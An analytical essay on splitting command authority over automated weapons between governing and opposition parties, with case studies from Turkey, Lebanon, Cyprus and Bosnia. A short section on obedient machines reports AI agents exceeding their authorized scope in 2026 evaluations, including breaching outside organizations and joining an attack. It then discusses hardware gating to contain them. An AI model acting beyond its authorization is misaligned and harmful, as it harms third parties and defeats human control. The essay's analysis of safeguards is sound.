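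Shutdown is also dangerous, because a governing party could switch off the units guarding parliament before sending in human troops loyal to it. The opposition could disarm the country during an invasion if its power to stop forces extended to the border. The table therefore limits the rule to forces at home, and each weapon could report a shutdown to all six holders so that nobody could shut one down secretly.

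The classification has to depend on what an order would do, because a government could otherwise label a domestic deployment "external defence" and avoid the opposition. The software gate that checks each weapon's orders would have to reject the external-defence key inside the country. This would hamper defence against an enemy that had already landed, and a government that controlled the navigation signals might evade the check by sending a drone a false location.

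### Updates and new key holders

If the governing party could change the weapons' software or choose the key holders on its own, it could get around the rule for domestic deployment. It could install an update that makes the weapons accept orders without the opposition's signature, or replace the minority leaders with people who would sign, and then send in the forces.

To prevent this, every group that can approve an update or replace holders must already be able to authorize a domestic deployment. If any group cannot, the real rule for domestic deployment is weaker than the official one. A 5-of-6 rule for deployment, for example, would not constrain a defence secretary who could approve updates alone.

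The word "update" has to include changes to more than the program that checks signatures. A weapon uses its map to locate the country's borders and its clock to determine when an order has expired, so changing either could turn a narrow order into a broad one. Retraining the AI system could change how it interprets orders without altering the surrounding code. Opposition holders would need engineers to examine these changes, because politicians would learn very little from looking at the files themselves.

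This strictness would let the opposition delay a repair if an enemy discovered a flaw in the weapons during a war. The governing party might exploit the urgency by hiding a harmful change in the repair. Engineers could reduce the problem by keeping the signature check in a small separate component that rarely needs updating, and allowing faster updates to other parts, such as a camera driver. But they would have to prove that those parts cannot affect the check.

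Replacing holders may need a stricter rule than domestic deployment. If one minority leader's signature were enough, a governing party that had won over one of them could replace the other and then remove the opposition's shares. Requiring both leaders' signatures prevents this. It also lowers the chance of success from 0.866 to 0.709 under the earlier assumptions, but that matters less for a change that can usually wait until the next day. A holder who has lost office should not be able to keep the share by refusing to sign, so ordinary handovers after an election would need outside proof of who the new holder is.

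If holders passed their shares to their successors when they left office, a party that lost an election could keep copies of the president's and majority leaders' shares, then receive the minority leaders' shares as the new opposition, giving it every share it needed. Each transfer therefore has to create new shares that do not work with the old ones. Brandão and Peralta ask designers to discuss such resharing as a response to leaks, including whether a qualified group must agree to it first.

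If the public key stays the same after resharing, the old shares still work together, so former holders from both parties could combine copies they had kept. A new public key solves this, but every weapon has to receive it. Simmons reached a similar conclusion about missile batteries. When a commander takes back launch authority, the code that the missile accepts has to change too. A submarine drone that was out of contact during a handover would continue to accept orders from the previous holders until it received the new key.

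### Valid orders and obedient machines

All these rules determine which orders are valid, but they don't ensure that an automated system obeys a valid order, stays within its terms or waits for one. In 2026, AI agents exceeded their authorized scope in several tests. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. METR reported in August that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation.

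A signature check can restrain such a system only if the system cannot act without passing it. Engineers could place the check in separate hardware that controls the motors and weapons, so that the AI planner could propose an attack but not carry it out. This would be a more convincing safeguard for a drone, which needs its motors to do any harm, than for a system that plans operations and sends instructions to other computers, because the planning system could do a great deal of damage through machines that don't require a signature.

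## Who counts as the opposition, and who chooses the holder

A rule for replacing key holders works only if the rightful new holder is clear. If a share is reserved for the opposition, the law has to determine which party is the opposition and who acts for it. A government that controlled either decision could give the share to an ally without changing the rest of the scheme.

### Why "minority leader" is the wrong label

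In the United States, reserving shares for the minority leaders would not always give them to the opposition, because a minority leader can belong to the president's own party. The opposition always has two of the four floor leaders, though their titles depend on which chambers it controls.

| Control of Congress | The opposition's two floor leaders | Who would hold shares reserved for "the minority leaders" |
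|---|---|---|
| President's party controls both chambers | Both minority leaders | Two opponents of the president |
| President's party controls only the House | House minority leader, Senate majority leader | One opponent, one member of the president's party |
| President's party controls only the Senate | House majority leader, Senate minority leader | One opponent, one member of the president's party |
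| Opposition controls both chambers | Both majority leaders | Two members of the president's party |

The last row will apply from January 2027. A better rule would reserve the shares for the floor leaders of whichever party does not hold the presidency.

The Senate of 2001 shows how much difference this makes. It was split 50 to 50, so the vice president's tie-breaking vote decided which party had the majority. The Democrats took control on January 3, the Republicans on January 20, when Dick Cheney became vice president, and the Democrats again in June, after Senator James Jeffords left the Republican Party. A share reserved for the minority leader would have changed hands three times in about five months, and a Republican would have held it at the end, under George W. Bush. Under the party rule, it would have moved once, to the Democratic leader on Bush's inauguration day.

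The law would also have to specify which party a president belongs to. Otherwise a president could resign from his party and claim that it was now in opposition. Defining his party as the one that nominated him would prevent this. If he ran as an independent, both large parties would be out of power and each could hold one share.

### Definitions in parliamentary systems

Britain's *Ministerial and other Salaries Act 1975* defines the Leader of the Opposition in either House as the member who leads, in that House, the largest party in opposition to the government, measured by seats in the Commons. If it is unclear which party or person qualifies, the Speaker of the Commons decides, and the Speaker's written certificate is final. This definition avoids the American problem because it depends on a party's relation to the government. It also requires the leader to sit in the chamber, which would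 have mattered in Turkey in 2026.

However, the Act exists to decide who receives a salary, so a wrong decision does little damage. Whoever certified the holder of a command share would be deciding who could block the government's orders. British Speakers leave their party when they take the post, which makes their power to certify easier to accept. Parliament of Australia's *The (official) Opposition* explains that if several parties there oppose the government and prefer to stay distinct, the largest is the official Opposition, and the Speaker decides if the numbers leave this unclear. But Australian Speakers usually remain members of the governing party, and the American Speaker leads the majority in the House, so neither should certify a holder alone.

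An ally of the government might stay out of the cabinet and claim to be the opposition. Fiji's constitution, in a copy kept by the Asia Pacific Forum, deals with this by letting only some members of parliament elect the Leader of the Opposition. It excludes members of the prime minister's party, members of any party that is in coalition with it or supports it, and independents who support the government. Someone still has to judge what "supports" means. Votes on the budget and on confidence in the government would probably be the fairest test, because they are public.

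In a multiparty system, the other opposition parties may distrust the largest one as much as they distrust the government. After Germany's 2025 election, the largest opposition party was the far-right AfD. The state could let all opposition legislators choose the holder together, or it could give two opposition parties a share each. But if only one of the two had to sign, the government could go to the more pliable party, and if both had to sign, either could obstruct every order.

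### India's missing leader

Requiring the opposition party to be a certain size can leave the office of opposition leader empty, as happened in India. Indian law resembles the British law but also requires the Speaker to recognize the leader. By long practice, Speakers did so only if the leader's party held at least a tenth of the seats, which meant 55 in the 543-seat lower house. Congress, the largest opposition party, won 44 seats in 2014 and 52 in 2019, so the office stayed empty from 2014 until Rahul Gandhi took it in 2024.

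Several appointment panels were supposed to include this leader. The law on the body that hears freedom-of-information appeals already provided a substitute, the leader of the largest opposition group. In 2014 Parliament added the same substitute to the panel that selects the head of the federal investigation bureau. The law on the Lokpal, a new anti-corruption ombudsman, named no substitute, and the government said it was waiting for Parliament to add one. In 2017 the Supreme Court held that the panel could act with the seat vacant. The government then asked the Congress leader in the chamber, Mallikarjun Kharge, to attend as a "special invitee". He refused, and the panel chose the first Lokpal in 2019 without him.

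A minimum size would therefore leave the reserved share without a holder after a landslide, when the governing party faces the fewest other checks. The Supreme Court's solution would also defeat the purpose of a command share. An appointment panel can work with a vacant seat, but if the weapons could be used without the reserved share whenever it was vacant, the governing party could command them alone.

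### Four ways to choose the holder

Letting the executive choose the holder is the weakest method. Fontana wants the opposition party to name its own people because a president would pick a moderate, who might easily become a "presidential supplicant". Barack Obama, for instance, could have chosen a more accommodating Republican than John McCain, such as Robert Gates. The party-balance rule for the Federal Election Commission has the same weakness.

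Voluntary offers are no more reliable. Fontana argues that winners share power when they are weak and need help, which is when they least need restraining. Gordon Brown became interested in a "government of all the talents" when his Labour Party was level with the Conservatives in the polls. Bill Clinton made a Republican, William Cohen, his defense secretary when Clinton needed to improve his own reputation on defense.

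A state could instead attach the share to an office, such as floor leader. This is quick, and everyone knows who the holder is. But parties choose leaders for their skill at winning elections and managing colleagues, and a leader may have little time to study military orders. The share would also give a government more reason to try to install a friendly leader.

Party nomination would allow the opposition to pick a specialist, perhaps a former defence minister. The law would then have to specify who speaks for the party, because its national committee, chair and legislators may each favour a different candidate. A court can replace the committee or the chair more easily than it can replace the legislators.

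If a simple majority of the legislature chose the holder, the governing party would control the decision in most parliaments. The legislature could reduce this risk by filling several reserved shares at once and giving each legislator one vote. With k shares to fill, any group with more than 1/(k + 1) of the votes can guarantee itself one share by voting for a single candidate. With two shares, a group needs more than a third of the votes.

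Nobody would have to define the opposition under this method, but it could still fail after a landslide. A party with more than two thirds of the votes could win both places by dividing its votes evenly between two candidates. There would have had to be 12 places for Congress, which won 44 seats in India in 2014, to be sure of one without allies.

Fontana has a related objection to minority powers that any group may use. An American statute lets any seven members of a House committee demand information from a federal agency, whatever their party. In Britain, Tony Blair's Labour Party used its greater numbers to dominate a question procedure formally open to everyone. Members of the governing party may similarly win a reserved share of command authority if they can compete for it.

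Letting only the opposition's legislators vote, as in Fiji, seems the best of these methods. Voters have elected them, their names are public, and they can meet within hours.

### When courts replace the party's leaders

A hostile government could get around the opposition's share of command authority by changing who runs the opposition. In June and July 2020, Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal, which had repeatedly sided with Nicolás Maduro's government, suspended the leaders of three large opposition parties: Acción Democrática, Primero Justicia and Voluntad Popular. It appointed new boards headed by dissident members and let them use the parties' names and symbols in that December's legislative election, which most of the opposition boycotted.

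If the party boards had nominated a holder, the court would effectively have chosen that person. If the sitting opposition legislators had chosen instead, they could have kept the court from controlling the share for a few months, since most of them rejected the new boards. But the boards' control of the parties' places on the ballot also let them influence who would sit as the opposition in the next assembly. Letting legislators choose therefore protects against a captured party only until the next election, unless the real opposition can run under another name.

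Turkey's case is less clear because the man the court installed had led the party before, and the complaint came from inside it. In November 2023, Özgür Özel defeated Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu for the leadership of the Republican People's Party (CHP), then the main opposition party. Delegates and a former mayor, Lütfü Savaş, sued, alleging vote buying and pressure on delegates, according to Anadolu Agency's *Turkish opposition CHP factions clash after court reinstates Kilicdaroglu as chairman*. The CHP denied wrongdoing. An Ankara court dismissed the suit in October 2025 because the party had since re-elected Özel, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkish court suspends CHP leadership, reinstates former chairman Kılıçdaroğlu*.

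On May 21, 2026, an appeal court declared the 2023 congress void. It provisionally suspended Özel and restored Kılıçdaroğlu until the ruling became final. The judges were unanimous and allowed two weeks for an appeal, according to the opposition newspaper BirGün's *Trustee appointed for the opposition* (2026), but the change of leaders took effect before any appeal.

Two days later, the party's members of parliament responded by holding a new election for chair of their parliamentary group. Under their rules the party chair automatically holds that post, so the ruling might have left it vacant, as Özel explained in remarks carried by Son Mühür's *SON DAKİKA Özgür Özel’den Kılıçdaroğlu’na "40 gün" ultimatomu*. Özel won 95 of 96 votes, and the other was invalid, according to Yeniçağ's *Özgür Özel CHP'nin Grup Başkanı oldu*. He and Kılıçdaroğlu then both planned to address the group's meeting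 in parliament on June 9. Sağkal and Gülkanat (2026), in *TBMM'de 'grup toplantısı' gerilimi son buldu*, report that Kılıçdaroğlu gave way that morning.

The restored leadership did not call the new congress that delegates wanted, according to Bianet's *Turkey’s main opposition party officially splits as Özel declares New Party* (2026). On July 24, Özel and 90 other members left to found the New Party, leaving the CHP with 44 seats. Haberler's *TBMM'de ana muhalefet değişti* (2026) reports that parliament's website listed the New Party as the second-largest party the same day, so it became the main opposition.

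If Turkey had reserved a command share for the leader of the largest opposition party, Kılıçdaroğlu would have held it for 64 days, from the ruling until the split. If the share had belonged to whomever that party's legislators elected, Özel would have kept it throughout, except for a possible two-day vacancy in May. The British definition also favours Özel, since Kılıçdaroğlu was not a member of parliament, but a Speaker from Turkey's governing party would have decided any doubtful case.

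A constitution that named the CHP would have done worse, because the share of command would have stayed with a party of 44 members. Switzerland's 1959 formula likewise assigned cabinet posts to four particular parties. Naming parties can work in an agreement among partners, but it is too rigid for a check on a government that may try to break up its opponents.

The appeal has not provided a quick remedy. The file took 56 days to reach the Court of Cassation, Turkey's highest court for such cases, according to Haberler's *Bölge Adliye Mahkemesi'nin "mutlak butlan" kararı Yargıtay'da* (2026). In September the restored leadership withdrew the party's appeal against the ruling that had restored it. Its spokesman said in Hürriyet's *CHP butlanda temyizden feragat etti* that it wanted to settle the case and hold an ordinary congress. Özel's allies said in Ekonomim's *CHP'nin temyizden feragat kararı*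 that the leadership feared a reversal and could not withdraw an appeal Özel had made as an injured party. The court had still not ruled around the start of November, and Türkiye Gazetesi's *CHP'de takvim ertelendi* reported that the congress might slip to autumn 2027.

The allegations may still be true. On November 18 a criminal court sentenced nine people to two years and one month in prison for interfering with the 2023 vote. They included Ekrem İmamoğlu, the jailed Istanbul politician who had presided over the congress. The court found that they had given delegates cash and phones, and had given jobs to delegates or their relatives, according to NTV's *CHP kurultay davasında gerekçeli karar açıklandı* (2026). The court relied partly on the civil ruling, and the defendants can appeal. But if the findings are right, a law that kept courts out of party elections entirely would have protected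 a leader whose supporters bought votes for him.

A reasonable compromise would let courts annul a party election and order a new one, but let the party's legislators choose who holds the share in the meantime. A court could then punish cheating without selecting the person who checks the government. The problem affects more than one party. Cumhuriyet's *Bir parti hakkında daha 'mutlak butlan' kararı verildi* (2026) reports that in June another Turkish court annulled the 2023 congress of the smaller Anavatan party.

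### Vacancies and handovers

The law should specify in advance what happens when a holder dies, goes to prison or changes sides, since few people will trust a procedure that the government invents afterwards. The table gives one possible set of rules, with illustrative time limits, for two opposition holders chosen by their party's legislators.

| Event | Who decides | When the new share takes effect | What happens in between |
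|---|---|---|---|
| Death or resignation | The party's legislators elect a successor | Within a day of the vote | The other opposition holder can consent or refuse alone |
| Arrest | The same legislators decide whether to replace the holder | Within a day of their vote | The system suspends the share, and nobody may sign in the holder's place |
| Holder joins the government or its party | The share lapses automatically | Within a day of electing a successor | The defector cannot sign |
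| A new party becomes the largest in opposition | An independent officer counts signed declarations from legislators | At once if it includes most of those who could elect the old holder, otherwise after 30 days | The old holder keeps the share |
| Election or change of government | The authority that certifies the new government | When the new government takes office | The old holders keep their shares |

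Parties can be slow to fill vacancies. In October 2023 House Republicans took 22 days to replace their Speaker after the House removed him. A deputy named in advance would help, but deputies should not hold working shares while the main holders are available. Otherwise, if an order needed only one opposition signature, the government could seek it from four people instead of two. The deputy's share could stay locked until the party's legislators voted to release it.

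A vacancy could also block the replacement procedure if both opposition holders must sign it. The law would then have to accept the legislators' recorded vote in place of the missing signature. If both opposition seats were empty, domestic deployments that needed an opposition signature would stop. A government therefore couldn't avoid the signature requirement by removing both holders, though an opposition could exploit the rule to block deployments by refusing to elect anyone.

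Arrest should be treated differently from death because a prisoner may sign under threat. Suspending the prisoner's share would prevent the jailers from using it. But the suspension should not reduce the number of signatures an order needs, since the government could then gain authority by making arrests. Permanent disqualification should wait for a final conviction. Turkey's political bans on İmamoğlu and the others likewise take effect only when the judgment becomes final, according to Bianet's *CHP 38. Kurultay Davası*.

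A holder can also join the government lawfully. On November 11, 1975, Australia's governor-general dismissed Gough Whitlam's government and asked Malcolm Fraser, the Leader of the Opposition, to form a caretaker one. If Australia had divided command between the prime minister and the opposition leader, Fraser could have held both shares that afternoon. A holder who enters government should therefore lose the reserved share immediately, even if the weapons need time to receive a new key. Orders that require the opposition would have to wait until the new key is in place.

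It is harder to decide how soon a new party should receive a share, because a quick transfer can help either the opposition or the government. It would have let Özel's party take over a share from Kılıçdaroğlu in July 2026. But a government could also lend legislators to a friendly new party until it was larger than the real opposition and could claim the share. The majority test in the table is meant to separate these cases. Özel took 91 of the CHP's 135 members with him, so his party would have received the share at once, while a party made up of the government's own former members would have to wait. A month's wait would at least give the public time to notice, and the law could exclude any party that had recently supported the government.

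Reissuing a share within a week or two seems administratively realistic. After the Turkish split, Ekonomim's *YENİ Parti ana muhalefet oldu* reported that parliament expected to settle committee seats and places on its presiding board the following week.

After an American election, the new Congress meets on January 3, but the new president takes office on January 20. Congressional leaders who take over on January 3 would need new shares that day. The division between government and opposition should stay the same until noon on January 20, because a defeated president commands the armed forces until then. The winner's party would hold the reserved shares during those weeks and would have a strong reason to refuse an order that might keep the loser in office. At noon on January 20, the outgoing president's party would become the opposition, and its floor leaders would take over the reserved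 shares.

If the loser refused to leave, keeping the old division would prevent him from getting the missing signature simply by declaring himself the winner. But if he also controlled the body that certifies the result, he could get around this by having himself certified, recognizing a friendly party as the opposition and asking for new keys. The existing opposition holders should therefore have to sign the change of keys after a disputed election, even if this delays a legitimate change.

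## Vetoes over armed forces in power-sharing states

Cyprus, Lebanon and Bosnia each gave rival communities a formal veto over some military decisions, which makes them the closest working precedents for a command share that can block an order. The vetoes limited the official armies, but a veto protects people much less when there are other armed forces it doesn't cover. Both communities in Cyprus had armed groups outside the army, Hezbollah kept a force that the Lebanese state could not control, and Bosnia did not merge its rival armies until ten years after its war, under heavy foreign pressure.

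### A community's veto and a losing party's veto

All three constitutions use consociational power-sharing, a way of governing divided societies that the political scientist Arend Lijphart described. Wolff and Cordell, in *Power Sharing*, list the four features he found in such systems:

- a grand coalition, in which parties from the different communities govern together
- autonomy for each community, mainly in cultural matters
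- proportionality in the voting system and in public jobs
- a veto for minorities

In a 1977 article, *Majority rule versus democracy in deeply divided societies*, Lijphart called the mutual veto "negative minority rule". A minority with a veto can stop a decision but cannot make one, and a reserved share of command authority has the same limit.

A veto given to a community stays with that community whoever wins elections. Cyprus registered Greek and Turkish voters on separate lists, and each group elected its own leader, so the Turkish Cypriot vice-president could never win the presidency and the Greek Cypriots could never expect to need his veto. A share of command reserved for the losing party would change hands when the governing party lost an election. Each large party would therefore have some reason to respect that share while in office, since it might need it later, unless it planned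 to stay in power regardless of elections.

In a grand coalition, the veto holder sits in the government, runs some ministries and sees government papers. An opposition leader would see only what the rules required the government to show. A community in a power-sharing state may also have its own territory, a foreign protector and armed men, while a losing party in a settled democracy usually has none of these. The losing party is therefore less able to defend its veto by force, but also less likely to raise a militia over a dispute.

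Wolff and Cordell count Switzerland, Austria, the Netherlands and (so far) Belgium among the classic cases where consociational government brought long periods of stable democracy, and Lebanon, Cyprus, Fiji and Malaysia among those where it did not. These cases provide little evidence about vetoes over armed forces, because the four stable countries did not have communities with rival armies when they shared power.

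### Cyprus: a veto before there was an army

Britain, Greece and Turkey agreed on the outline of the Cypriot constitution in 1959, and the constitution took effect at independence in August 1960. It gave Turkish Cypriots, a little under a fifth of the population, three of the ten ministers and a vice-president with the same veto as the Greek Cypriot president.

Article 50 of the constitution, as published in the Constitute Project's *Cyprus 1960 (rev. 2013)*, let either of the two leaders, acting alone, veto laws on the size and composition of the armed forces, military spending, weapons imports and the granting of bases to allies. The veto also applied to declarations of war, martial law, emergency measures and the "distribution and stationing of forces", but did not cover the normal functioning of the police. Article 57 extended it to decisions of the Council of Ministers on the same subjects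 and gave each leader four days to use it. If neither objected in that time, the decision took effect.

The vice-president's veto over where forces were stationed comes closest to a share of command, because it could have stopped a cabinet decision to move troops into a Turkish Cypriot town. But it applied only to decisions of the cabinet and the legislature. An officer who moved troops on his own authority would not have needed the vice-president's consent, and the soldiers' rifles would have worked without it.

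Article 129 provided for an army of 2,000, 60 percent Greek and 40 percent Turkish, and allowed conscription only if the president and vice-president agreed. Under Article 131, the two leaders jointly appointed the heads of the army, the police and the gendarmerie. One of the three had to be a Turk, and each had to have a deputy from the other community.

The constitution fixed the ratio of Greeks to Turks in the army but not whether they would serve in the same units. President Makarios wanted full integration. Vice-President Fazıl Küçük would accept mixed battalions but insisted on separate companies within them. Article 132 gave him some support, since it required forces stationed in areas populated almost entirely by one community to belong to that community. The cabinet's majority sided with Makarios, and Küçük vetoed its decision on October 20, 1961. Country Studies' *1963 Constitutional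 Breakdown*, which reproduces a Library of Congress study, describes this as the only time he used the power. Makarios then announced that Cyprus could not afford an army, and planning for it stopped.

The veto therefore prevented a majority from deciding alone what kind of army would police both communities, as intended, but it also left the republic without the army that its constitution required. IACL-AIDC Blog's *The role of “smallness” in the Cyprus constitutional breakdown of 1963* calls Article 129 one of three fundamental provisions that were dead letters from the start, because they could work only if the two communities cooperated.

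Paramilitary forces then grew in both communities. The veto probably contributed by removing the official alternative, but it did not create the armed groups. Greek Cypriots had begun an armed revolt against the British in 1955, and Turkish Cypriots had organized their own underground force before independence. A treaty of alliance also allowed Greece to station 950 troops on the island and Turkey 650, so leaders on both sides had foreign soldiers nearby.

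It is more doubtful that the military veto brought down the constitution. Fontana blames mutual vetoes for the paralysis of the Cypriot state. The UN mediator, Plaza (1965), also found in *Report of the United Nations Mediator on Cyprus to the Secretary-General* that the arrangements invited deadlock, but he gave most weight to two deadlocks, over taxes and separate town councils. The tax dispute came from a different rule, which required a majority of each community's representatives to pass a tax law. Turkish Cypriot leaders instead said that the constitution had never had a fair trial because the Greek Cypriots did not intend to honour the parts that protected the minority.

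On November 30, 1963, President Makarios of Cyprus proposed thirteen constitutional amendments, including the abolition of both leaders' vetoes. Fighting broke out three weeks later, and barricades in Nicosia soon kept Vice-President Küçük and the Turkish ministers from their offices. The remaining government then formed a national guard, introduced conscription and bought large quantities of arms. The constitution still required Küçük's agreement to these measures or let him veto them, but he could not attend the meetings, and the forces could operate without his approval.

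In July 1974 that same national guard, which the majority had created after escaping the minority's veto, overthrew the majority's own president, Makarios. Greek officers commanded the guard, and the military government in Athens supported the coup. Turkey invaded five days later.

Cyprus is good evidence that a veto used while a force is being designed can prevent the force from being created. An opposition with a say over the software and keys of an automated army could cause a similar stalemate. Cyprus is weaker evidence about what happens when an existing force cannot act without several signatures, because its planned force was never created.

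### Lebanon: eleven ministers out of thirty

In Lebanon, ministers can veto major military decisions if they make up more than a third of the cabinet. The constitution, as amended in 1990 at the end of a fifteen-year civil war, makes the president commander-in-chief but puts the armed forces under the authority of the Council of Ministers (Article 49). Under Article 65, the ministers decide by consensus if they can and otherwise by a majority of those present. But a list of basic matters, including war and peace, general mobilization and a state of emergency, requires the votes of two thirds of the whole cabinet.

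Basic decisions need two thirds of the cabinet, so in a cabinet of 30, any 11 ministers can block one. They can also stop the cabinet from meeting, because Article 65 also sets the quorum at two thirds, and bring the government down, because under Article 69 a cabinet falls if it loses more than a third of its members. Lebanese politicians call this power a "blocking third", and any 11 ministers acting together have it, whatever their community or party.

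Hezbollah, the Shiite party and armed movement backed by Iran, got its blocking third by using its weapons. It had kept its arms when other militias disbanded after the civil war, in order to fight the Israeli occupation of the south. The opposition's ministers left the government in 2006. In May 2008 the government decided to shut down Hezbollah's private telephone network, and within days Hezbollah's fighters and their allies took over much of west Beirut. The army did not stop them, and the cabinet withdrew its decision. Under the Doha Agreement of May 21, the majority received 16 ministers in a new cabinet, the opposition 11 and the president 3. The parties promised not to resign from the cabinet or obstruct its work, and not to use weapons for political gain.

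In January 2011 the opposition brought down the next government over a dispute unrelated to the army. A UN-backed tribunal was preparing charges over the murder of former prime minister Rafik Hariri, and Hezbollah wanted the government of his son Saad to end its cooperation. The formula had changed by then, so Hezbollah and its allies formally held only 10 of the 30 posts. All 10 ministers resigned, and an eleventh, nominated by the president to a seat intended to be neutral, completed the blocking third by resigning with them. The case shows the risk of giving the deciding share to a supposedly independent person, and of letting holders use a military veto to bargain over other subjects. Holders of a command share should at least be unable to use it to bring down a government.

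Hezbollah no longer had enough ministers to block the cabinet when the question of its weapons came up. Prime Minister Nawaf Salam's government, formed in February 2025 after Hezbollah's defeat in a war with Israel, had 24 members, five of them Shiites. If all five left, the remaining 19 would still exceed the 16 needed for a quorum and for a two-thirds vote.

On August 5, 2025, Lebanon's cabinet told the army to prepare a plan to restrict weapons to the state's forces by the end of the year, as Naharnet's *Shiite ministers walk out as cabinet tasks army with drafting plan* reports. The cabinet did not vote, according to The National's *Lebanese President Joseph Aoun pledges to disarm Hezbollah despite resistance* (2025), and Hezbollah rejected the decision. Two days later, every Shiite minister walked out, and half an hour after that the remaining ministers approved the objectives of an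 American disarmament proposal. L'Orient Today's *Cabinet adopts 'objectives' laid out in US proposal for Hezbollah disarmament* (2025) reports that the information minister denied any breach of the National Pact, the understanding that the country's religious communities govern together. The preamble to the constitution denies legitimacy to any authority that contradicts this coexistence. The walkout therefore rested on a claim that the other ministers could not properly decide without the Shiites, even with enough votes.

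The five Shia ministers walked out again on September 5 when the army commander arrived to present his plan, according to The New Arab's *Lebanese cabinet backs army plan on Hezbollah disarmament despite Shia ministers walkout* (2025). The cabinet welcomed the plan but set no clear timetable. In January 2026 the army said it had largely completed the first phase, south of the Litani River. In February the cabinet gave the army at least four months for the second phase, but Hezbollah rejected the timeline, according to MCAC's *Hezbollah rejects disarmament plan and government’s four-month timeline* (2026).

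In March the cabinet went further and ordered the security forces to prevent attacks from Lebanese territory and arrest those responsible, according to *US seeks southern Lebanon ceasefire in exchange for greater pressure on Hezbollah* (2026) from Israel National News, a partisan Israeli outlet. Yet UN peacekeepers kept finding unauthorized weapons in the south from June to October, according to a UN report summarized in Libnanews' *Lebanon* (2026). The Washington Institute's *Lebanon's Framework Is Stuck in Neutral* concluded in November that Beirut had so far preferred to avoid a conflict with Hezbollah.

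An informal veto can outlast a formal one, as an episode that autumn shows. In October the authorities stopped a truck carrying half a tonne of Hezbollah's explosives towards Beirut. Some ministers wanted to send the case to the Judicial Council, the country's highest criminal court for state security. The Shiite parties could not outvote them, but Naharnet's *All you need to know about Thursday's Cabinet session* (2026) relays reports that the Shiite ministers attended only after being guaranteed that there would be no surprise vote. The cabinet postponed the referral, and this time the ministers of a party hostile to Hezbollah walked out.

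On December 1 the cabinet made the referral after all. Hezbollah's two ministers left before the decision, but the two from its ally Amal stayed, as Arab News' *Hezbollah’s mobilization fails to stop government sending explosives case to Judicial Council* reports. Hezbollah's supporters then blocked major roads around Beirut, and a car struck and killed a soldier during the unrest, according to Khaleej Times' *Lebanon govt hardens stance on Hezbollah; soldier killed in street protests* (2026).

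Hezbollah has also avoided an open break with the government. Abou Zeid (2026), in *Parliament session outcome*, describes its members leaving the chamber in September before a vote of confidence, which the government won by 68 to 12. Voting against the government would have raised the question of why the party still had two ministers in it. Leaving let the party object without stopping anything. Someone whose approval is required for a military order could not object this way, because their absence would block the order.

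In Lebanon, the veto mainly protected an existing private army. It may also have protected Shiites from domination by a state led by other communities, as many of Hezbollah's supporters would see it. But it did not give the country shared control over war. Hezbollah started the fighting with Israel in July 2006 and again in October 2023 without asking for the two-thirds vote that Article 65 requires, because its fighters did not take orders from the cabinet. The Lebanese army remained too weak, and too dependent on agreement among the communities, to stop Hezbollah or to defend the country in its place.

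This makes Lebanon a limited guide to command shares in a country whose opposition is unarmed, because such an opposition could not take over the capital if the government ignored its refusal. The danger of a second force outside the rule still applies, but in a state with an automated army, a governing party is more likely than the opposition to own that force.

### Bosnia: three commanders

Bosnia and Herzegovina comes closest to dividing command itself. Its constitution is an annex to the Dayton Agreement, which ended a war among Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats in 1995. The country has two largely self-governing entities, the Serb-led Republika Srpska and a Federation in which most Bosniaks and Croats live. The head of state is a three-member presidency, with one member from each people. Article V(5) of the constitution gives each member "civilian command authority over armed forces".

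For most decisions, the presidency has a more carefully designed veto than Cyprus had. Under Article V(2), the members must try to reach consensus, but two of them may decide if every effort fails. The outvoted member then has three days to declare that the decision would destroy a vital interest of his or her entity. A Serb member's declaration goes to the Republika Srpska assembly, and a Bosniak or Croat member's goes to that group's delegates in the Federation's upper house. If two thirds of the assembly or delegates confirm the declaration within ten days, the decision does not take effect.

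A member therefore needs wide support among his or her own community's politicians to sustain an ordinary veto. That requirement would be a useful check on an eccentric or corrupt holder of a reserved share, but a ten-day procedure is much too slow for most military orders.

Command of Bosnia's army follows a stricter rule. The constitution at first left the country's two entities with separate armies and barred each army from entering the other entity's territory without consent. A 2005 defence law merged the armies from January 2006 and required the presidency to exercise supreme command by consensus, so any of its three members can block an order immediately, without having to justify the veto to a court or legislature.

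In August 2021 the Serb member, Milorad Dodik, used this power to refuse consent for army helicopters to help put out wildfires in Herzegovina. His party was boycotting state institutions because the international official who supervises the peace agreement had just outlawed genocide denial. The helicopters threatened nobody, but their use was one of the few decisions that required his consent, so withholding it was an easy way to put pressure on the other members.

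A command-share scheme could avoid this abuse by letting unarmed aircraft fly disaster relief without an opposition signature. It could not remove the incentive, because opposition leaders could still demand concessions for signing any other order the government badly wants.

Requiring consensus has probably made it very difficult for one community in Bosnia to use the joint army against another, but the army's weakness is part of the reason. *Merging Competing Militaries After Civil Wars* (Licklider, 2013) finds that political concerns severely limited what the new force could do. The force was also one of only two among the paper's eleven cases that kept former enemies in separate units. The European Union has kept troops in the country since 2004 and sent reinforcements during a confrontation between Republika Srpska and the state in March 2025. Bosnia has therefore never had to rely on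 its three commanders alone for its security.

The threat of separate forces also remains. In December 2021 the Republika Srpska assembly voted to begin withdrawing from Bosnia's joint army, tax bodies and judicial bodies, though it later postponed the plan. A region can make this threat because it has a police force, a budget and a border, but an opposition party spread across a country would find it much harder to do so.

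### What the peace studies compare

Statistical studies offer a wider view than three countries can, but nearly all of them examine settlements between groups that have been fighting. *Military Power-Sharing and Inclusion in Peace Processes* (Bell, Gluckstein and colleagues, 2018) defines military power-sharing broadly to include joint command, the merger of rival forces, and quotas for former fighters or ethnic groups. None of these is quite the same as a right to refuse an order.

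The best-known positive result comes from Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie. They examined 38 civil wars that ended in negotiated settlements between 1945 and 1998, counted how many of four kinds of power-sharing (political, territorial, military and economic) each agreement promised, and estimated the risk that war would return. The more kinds an agreement contained, the longer peace tended to last. This result concerns whole packages, so it does not show what a military veto would do by itself.

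In a second study, Hoddie and Hartzell looked at whether the parties had carried out the military terms of their settlements, and found that a return to war was less likely where they had. Anna Jarstad and Desirée Nilsson studied how implementation related to how long peace lasted, using 83 peace agreements in 40 conflicts between 1989 and 2004. They found that carrying out military and territorial terms was associated with lasting peace, but found no such effect for political power-sharing. According to Bell and colleagues, the same study found that only a third of the military arrangements were fully implemented.

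Katherine Glassmyer and Nicholas Sambanis, however, found that merging rebels into the army did not make renewed war less likely once they accounted for other factors, such as political power-sharing, though they allowed that well-run mergers might still help. Licklider's case studies do not settle the disagreement. All eleven countries created a merged army, but in several, politicians later broke the agreement, turned the army against their opponents or let it collapse. Politicians who can wreck a merged army could probably also get around a rule requiring other parties to consent to its use.

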